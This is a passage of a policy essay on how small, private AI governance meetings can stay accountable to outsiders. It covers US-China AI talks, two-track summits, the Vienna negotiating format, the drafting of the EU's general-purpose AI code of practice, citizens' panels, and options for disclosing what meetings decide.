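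Keeping the group small and on good terms did not remove the conflict of interest either. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips. Bessent told CNBC that the military understanding had nothing to do with this competition. He may be right about a rule that both armies would want to follow anyway, since neither wants a machine to start a war by mistake. Sharing test results is harder, because the results reveal how good each side's models are. Kyle Chan of Brookings suggests starting with technical information that isn't sensitive, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

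It is unclear whether the exchange due by November took place, because there is no public confirmation that the officials met. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese news report, said that both sides had confirmed it for the 27th. Three days before that date, Caixin's opinion article *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described it as planned and urged the two governments to discuss what developers must do before releasing a system.

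A meeting alone will not be enough to make the warning channel work. EconoTimes found no public information on who would staff it, which incidents each side should report, or what the other should do after an alert. Suppose each government's monitors notice 1,000 suspicious events a year, two of which threaten the other country. If they pass on both of those and 5 per cent of the harmless ones, the other side receives about 52 warnings, 50 of them false, and officials might stop paying attention. If the monitors wait until they are certain, the warning may come after the damage and look like an excuse. American and Chinese experts could work out a sensible threshold for reporting in private, but the people who answer the alerts in both countries would need to know it.

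## Can a meeting stay small and still answer to those outside?

The people who staff that warning channel only need to know which threshold the experts chose. Other outsiders want to be able to change what a private meeting decides, and organisers can't invite them all. They can instead hold a wider meeting alongside the small one, let a few speakers represent many governments, invite comments on drafts, or ask a panel of ordinary citizens for advice. All of these can fail if the people in the small meeting listen and then do what they had already planned.

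### A second track

Velasco and colleagues want AI summits to have two tracks. In one, a core group of governments would negotiate about the most advanced AI, while in the other, a larger and more varied group would discuss how AI could serve the public. A host who wanted to talk about jobs or culture, as the French did in Paris, could then do so without lengthening the negotiators' agenda.

One proposal suggests 16 possible members for the core group, based on their AI capabilities, authority over developers, expert talent and regulation: Australia, Canada, China, the European Union, France, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, Singapore, South Korea, Spain, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom and the United States. Leading AI companies would also take part, perhaps only as observers.

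Participants in the second track would have no power over the first. The core governments would set their own agenda, form the steering committee for the whole series, and choose each host from among themselves. Velasco and colleagues also advise concentrating any political declaration on the first track. If delegates on the second track decided that companies should test advanced models in more languages before release, the core group wouldn't have to discuss the idea or explain why it hadn't.

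Thirteen of the governments that signed the Bletchley Park declaration are missing from the list, including all five from Africa and Latin America. They would lose a place they already had, and in Bernauer and Gampfer's experiments that kind of change lowered people's ratings most. Switzerland is missing too, so under these rules it could not have bid to host the 2027 summit.

Velasco and colleagues reply that countries with fewer resources already take part in global institutions that deal with AI more broadly. But they also argue for the summits on the grounds that no other forum concentrates on the most capable systems. The UN's Global Dialogue, which began after they wrote, now lets every country raise concerns about those systems, though nobody makes commitments there.

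Organisers could give the second track some influence over the first without adding anyone to the negotiations. For example, they could let its participants put one item on the core group's agenda each year, and require the core group to answer their recommendations in writing. The core group could still reject the recommendations, but it would have to give reasons that outsiders could criticise.

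### A few speakers for many governments

Diplomats found another way to keep a conversation small during talks on the Cartagena Protocol, a treaty on trade in living genetically modified organisms. In February 1999, governments met in Cartagena, Colombia, to finish the text but could not agree. The unsettled questions included how the treaty would relate to trade agreements and how it would treat modified crops meant for food or animal feed (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, *Summary report, 12–19 March 2008*, 2008).

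Governments tried again in Vienna that September. IATP (1999), an American institute that follows farm trade, estimated that 300 representatives of more than 115 governments attended, along with 70 people from other organisations. The governments had formed five groups, and each group chose two spokespersons, whom the Earth Negotiations Bulletin named. The chairman, the Colombian minister Juan Mayr, had the chief spokespersons draw coloured balls from a bag to set the speaking order. He then asked each group for its views and questioned speakers whose positions were unclear. Advisers could speak when their chief spokesperson asked them to. According to Third World Network, an advocacy group based in Malaysia, delegates and observers found the exchanges franker than before.

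There were five chief spokespersons, the same number of people as in the smaller student groups that Fay and colleagues studied, where discussion worked as a dialogue. The frankness is more surprising, because Stasavage's theory predicts that negotiators will posture when their own side can see them concede. The organisers in Vienna had not invited the press, which may have helped. The groups had also spent the first two days consulting among themselves, so the spokespersons knew what their own side would accept. But the only evidence for the frankness is the impression of people who were there.

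In *Commodities*, Pythoud calls the Vienna meeting a significant success on modified food crops, both in substance and in how negotiators dealt with one another. GRAIN, a group that campaigns for small farmers, said the talks had ended in deadlock again because six exporting countries, including the United States and Canada, would concede nothing that might restrict their trade. Both accounts can be true, because the meeting ended without a final agreement, but Mayr built one group's proposal into a new draft, and governments adopted the treaty in Montreal in January 2000. Vienna was one of three rounds of informal consultations between Cartagena and Montreal, so nobody can say how much it contributed.

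Diplomats have since copied the format, which they call the "Vienna setting". According to InforMEA, an online guide to environmental treaties, each group has one or two representatives with authority to make a deal on its behalf. The governments that rejected the Copenhagen Accord had not given that authority to the leaders who wrote it.

However, the Vienna setting gives every group the same number of spokespersons, whatever its size. The six exporters had two, and so did the group containing nearly all the other developing countries. A government that disagreed with its own group had to persuade the group or stay silent. Companies and campaigners could watch but had no spokesperson of their own.

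An AI summit could use the same format if governments first formed groups they trusted to speak for them. China and the United States would probably each insist on having their own seat. An organiser could also offer one seat to trade unions and another to patients' groups, and let them choose their own speakers. The organiser would then not have to decide which union to invite, but the unions would have to agree on what to say.

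### Drafting with a thousand participants

In the European Union, a small group of experts wrote a code of practice on which about a thousand people could comment. The code explains in detail how companies that provide general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks, can meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. Signing it is voluntary, but it gives a company an easier way to show that it is obeying the law.

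The European Commission (2024) invited companies, civil society groups, academics and others to apply to take part. Nearly 1,000 people attended the opening meeting online that September. They could join any of four working groups, which discussed successive drafts. They could comment during the meetings or in writing within two weeks. Thirteen independent experts chaired the groups and wrote the text.

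Companies that provide the models also had separate workshops with the chairs. The European Commission's *First workshop for general-purpose AI model providers* (2024) announced that the Chatham House Rule would apply and that every participant in the wider process would receive high-level minutes. In principle, the companies could speak frankly and the other participants would learn the substance of what they said.

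In practice, the minutes never reached the other participants, according to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*. Corporate Europe Observatory and its partner in the investigation, LobbyControl, both campaign against corporate lobbying. They drew on interviews with insiders and leaked lobbying papers, and found that the reported list of workshop invitees included 15 American companies, nearly half the total. About 350 other organisations had to submit questions in advance through an online tool and vote for the ones they liked. The Commission's AI Office usually took the ten most popular. Participants could not unmute themselves or type comments during the meetings, so they reacted with emojis. The organisers held a workshop for civil society only after the third draft, when they said that only minor changes were still possible.

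Kroet (2025), in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*, quotes the reply of Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier, who denied any "structural favouring" and said that everyone had the same opportunity to take part through the same channels. This is hard to reconcile with the Commission's own announcement, which offered model providers workshops in addition to the meetings open to everyone. A better defence is that the law called for unequal treatment. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) explains that the AI Act gives model providers the leading role in drafting the code and other participants a supporting one.

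Google complained to the Commission of the opposite problem, that other participants heavily outnumbered model developers. They did, but a participant who can only send an emoji has less influence than one who can talk to the drafters. Chatham House's *The EU’s new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) reports that some people praised the process as inclusive but thought its speed and the technical knowledge it required kept others from taking part fully.

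### What changed between the drafts

The second draft required companies to assess the risk of "large-scale, illegal discrimination". Google and Microsoft asked in identical words for this assessment to become optional, and the third draft, published in March 2025, made it optional. The third draft also weakened the copyright rules. The second would have prohibited uses of a model that infringe copyright, whereas the third called only for "reasonable efforts" to reduce the risk of infringing output.

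The drafters made the change on discrimination because they thought other parts of the AI Act, and other laws on data protection and online services, dealt with such risks better, according to *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) from the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT). CDT replied that those laws don't cover the risks that come from general-purpose models themselves. Civil society participants added, in 5Rights Foundation's *Joint letter on behalf of Civil Society participants* (2025), that the draft departed from the international scientific report on AI safety, which accepts that such models can threaten fundamental rights.

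The identical wording shows that the two companies coordinated, and the timing suggests that the drafters listened. But the companies made these requests in papers for national governments, which had their own influence over the code, so circulating full minutes of the workshops would not have exposed this lobbying. Nemitz and Oueslati (2025), in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, complained that a few leading American companies again had privileged access near the end of the process.

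The companies also had influence that no change to the meetings would have removed. A voluntary code achieves little if the main developers refuse to sign it, so the drafters needed terms the companies would accept. Meta's chief lobbyist had said the company would not sign without significant changes, and Google had expressed doubts about taking part.

Even so, access to the workshops did not guarantee a signature. The Commission published the final code in July 2025, and Kroet (2025) reported that about 26 companies were among the first to sign. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* gives a later count of 21 signatories to the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Meta, Apple and Hugging Face were on the reported list for the workshops but are not among the signatories. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.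 TechInformed noted that no Chinese company was on the first list.

There is little evidence yet on whether signing changes what companies do. *MÖVE* (2026), a study of AI models for use by German public bodies, compared 18 models from signatories with 21 from other developers. Signatories disclosed more about how customers may use their models, but no more about training data or computing costs. The two groups differ in other ways (for example, more of the non-signatories publish their models' weights), and signatories may have told regulators things they did not tell the public.

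After the code came out, interpreting it fell to a smaller group, a taskforce that the signatories formed and the AI Office chairs. According to Digital Magazin's *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle*, a German trade report, the taskforce discussed in July 2026 when a company may assess only the risk its model adds to existing risk. The AI Office said this was acceptable only in exceptional circumstances and with strict proof. It published a report of the meeting 17 days later, so outsiders could see the interpretation, but a writers' group that disliked it had no seat on the taskforce from which to object.

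### Citizens' panels

Most comments on a long technical draft come from organisations with staff to write them. Citizens' panels instead recruit members of the public, usually by lottery. The members question experts over several days and then make recommendations. Unlike representatives of charities and unions, they do not speak for an organisation.

In 2023, the campaign group Connected by Data ran a People's Panel on AI alongside the Bletchley Park summit. Its 11 members followed the AI Fringe, a series of public events in London that week, and then made recommendations. The ministers and executives at the summit had not asked for this advice and did not have to respond to it.

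The organisers looked for signs of the panel's influence afterwards. Two weeks after the summit, Connected by Data's *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 6* (2023) noted that another group had mentioned the panel in its account of an event on AI and climate change, and asked readers to report any other mentions. The following March, Connected by Data (2024) claimed that the panel was still having a "ripple effect" on policy discussions. It did not name a decision that the panel had changed, though it would have had good reason to publicise one.

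A panel of 11 is also too small for random selection alone to make it representative of a country. A group that makes up a tenth of the population would have a 31 per cent chance of having no members on the panel (0.9^11). With 40 places, the chance falls to about 1.5 per cent. Organisers usually deal with this by reserving places by age, sex, region and so on, but a panel of 11 has few places to reserve.

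A later panel in French-speaking Switzerland had 40 members. EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) presents the panel's 20 proposals from November 2025, alongside a survey of 734 residents. A university research centre organised the panel with another university. It is hard to find a citizens' panel on AI whose advice led to a particular decision. One likely reason is that most organisers have lacked the power to make such decisions.

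The residents' panel in Cambridge, Massachusetts, had more influence over recombinant DNA research in the 1970s because the city council was waiting for its advice. Ireland has used the same approach nationally. Its parliament set up a citizens' assembly that recommended changing the constitutional ban on abortion in 2017, and voters removed the ban in a referendum the next year. Fine Gael's *Government should establish Citizens’ Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that an Irish parliamentary committee now wants such an assembly for AI. In Britain, the University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* describes a proposal for a permanent assembly, which could keep up with AI as it changes every few months.

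Experts at a closed meeting on AI could estimate the risk while a citizens' panel judges how much of it to accept, roughly as the Cambridge residents did. The citizens wouldn't need to hear the dangerous technical details, but they would have to trust the experts' estimate, so they should hear about any disagreement over it.

### What to publish, and when

Organisers of a closed meeting can still disclose some of it. Each kind of disclosure below makes a different part of the meeting public.

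| Disclosure | Part of privacy it gives up | Likely effect on frankness |
|---|---|---|
| Guest list | Who attended | Small, unless attending is itself risky |
| Declared interests | Who attended, in more detail | Small |
| Readout | What the meeting concluded | Small, if it names no speakers |
| Delayed transcript | Who said what, after a wait | Larger, especially for people building a career |
| Comment before adoption | What the meeting is about to conclude, and part of the control over who takes part | Small, if only the draft is public |

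A guest list is useful to participants as well as to outsiders. The European Commission published a document on the organisations taking part in drafting the code of practice, but when Nicole Pfister Fetz of the European Writers' Council asked for the names of the individuals, she did not get them. To find allies, she wrote down the names she saw on her screen and looked them up afterwards. The companies' representatives had less need to do this because they met one another at the workshops.

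Names alone don't show who has a stake in the result. The Commission hired three consultancies to support the drafting, and their work reportedly included summarising written comments. This gave them some influence. If 400 organisations each sent five pages, the 13 drafters would have 2,000 pages to read each round and would have to rely heavily on summaries. One of the consultancies, Wavestone, had helped Microsoft sell its AI assistant to French companies, and another, the Centre for European Policy Studies, had Google, Meta and Microsoft among its paying members. Euronews (2025) reported that the two campaign groups were taking a complaint about these ties to the European Ombudsman, who investigates EU institutions.

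Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management, told the campaigners that such ties do not automatically amount to a conflict of interest. He thought it important to know whether the consultancies had declared them and whether the Commission had checked. A public declaration would have answered the first question with almost no loss of frankness, because it doesn't reveal what anybody said. It can be as simple as the title page of Velasco and colleagues' proposal, which lists each author's employer. Readers weighing the proposal's advice to include leading AI companies can see that two of its authors worked for Google DeepMind.

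A readout is most useful when outsiders can check it later. On 3 December 2026, American officials met the companies that had signed the White House accord. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports the White House's readout, which named the companies and gave deadlines. The companies are to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December, and to aim for an independent board committee to review their compliance by the end of January. On 1 January, anyone can ask whether the companies have hired auditors, without knowing who argued for what at the meeting. The readout also repeated the government's view that recent AI discoveries about encryption posed no "immediate and widespread threat", but outsiders could only take this on trust because the reasoning was not included.

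When a meeting produces a judgement, its public summary should also report any disagreement. Britain's Government Digital Service (2026) summarised an expert panel's June meeting by describing what "members" discussed about voice AI in government call centres. That wording protects individuals, but readers can't tell whether the members agreed. Organisers could publish the number who dissented and their reasons while withholding names. This avoids the problem in Fehrler and Hughes's experiment, where people misled one another once an observer could see how each had voted. If two of seven members dissent, outsiders would have to guess which of 21 possible pairs it was. When everyone agrees, however, the count reveals each member's view.

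Transcripts give outsiders much more to check, but the Federal Reserve's experience suggests that publishing them even five years later changes how people speak. By then, AI companies might also have replaced a model several times, and the officials who approved it might have left office. A shorter delay makes the record more useful but makes speakers more careful. The journalists at Asilomar waited only until the conference ended, and Berg credited them with increasing public trust. But most of the scientists there had less to fear from publicity than a company employee would. Organisers would also have to remove any instructions for a cyberattack, which no delay makes safe to publish.

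Of the disclosures in the table, only a chance to comment before adoption lets outsiders change the result. It does little to discourage frankness in the meeting, because outsiders can criticise a draft without knowing who wrote which sentence. But they need time. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025) gave participants 19 days to respond in writing. Large companies have whole teams for such work, while many civil society groups relied on one or two people to follow the entire process. Some deadlines for requesting a speaking slot passed before the organisers had shared the document under discussion. Organisers could make comments harder to ignore by publishing the main objections with the drafters' answers, and by asking for views on the agenda before setting it.

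Outsiders may still find problems after adoption. A member of the European Parliament complained that the AI Act requires companies to keep information on the energy they use to develop a model, while the code appears to allow exceptions. Digital Policy Alert's *European Ombudswoman opened inquiry into possible discrepancies* dates the resulting inquiry to 19 February 2026, seven months after the code came out. The European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation* says she has asked the Commission to explain. The complaint required only the two published texts, not a record of the workshops.
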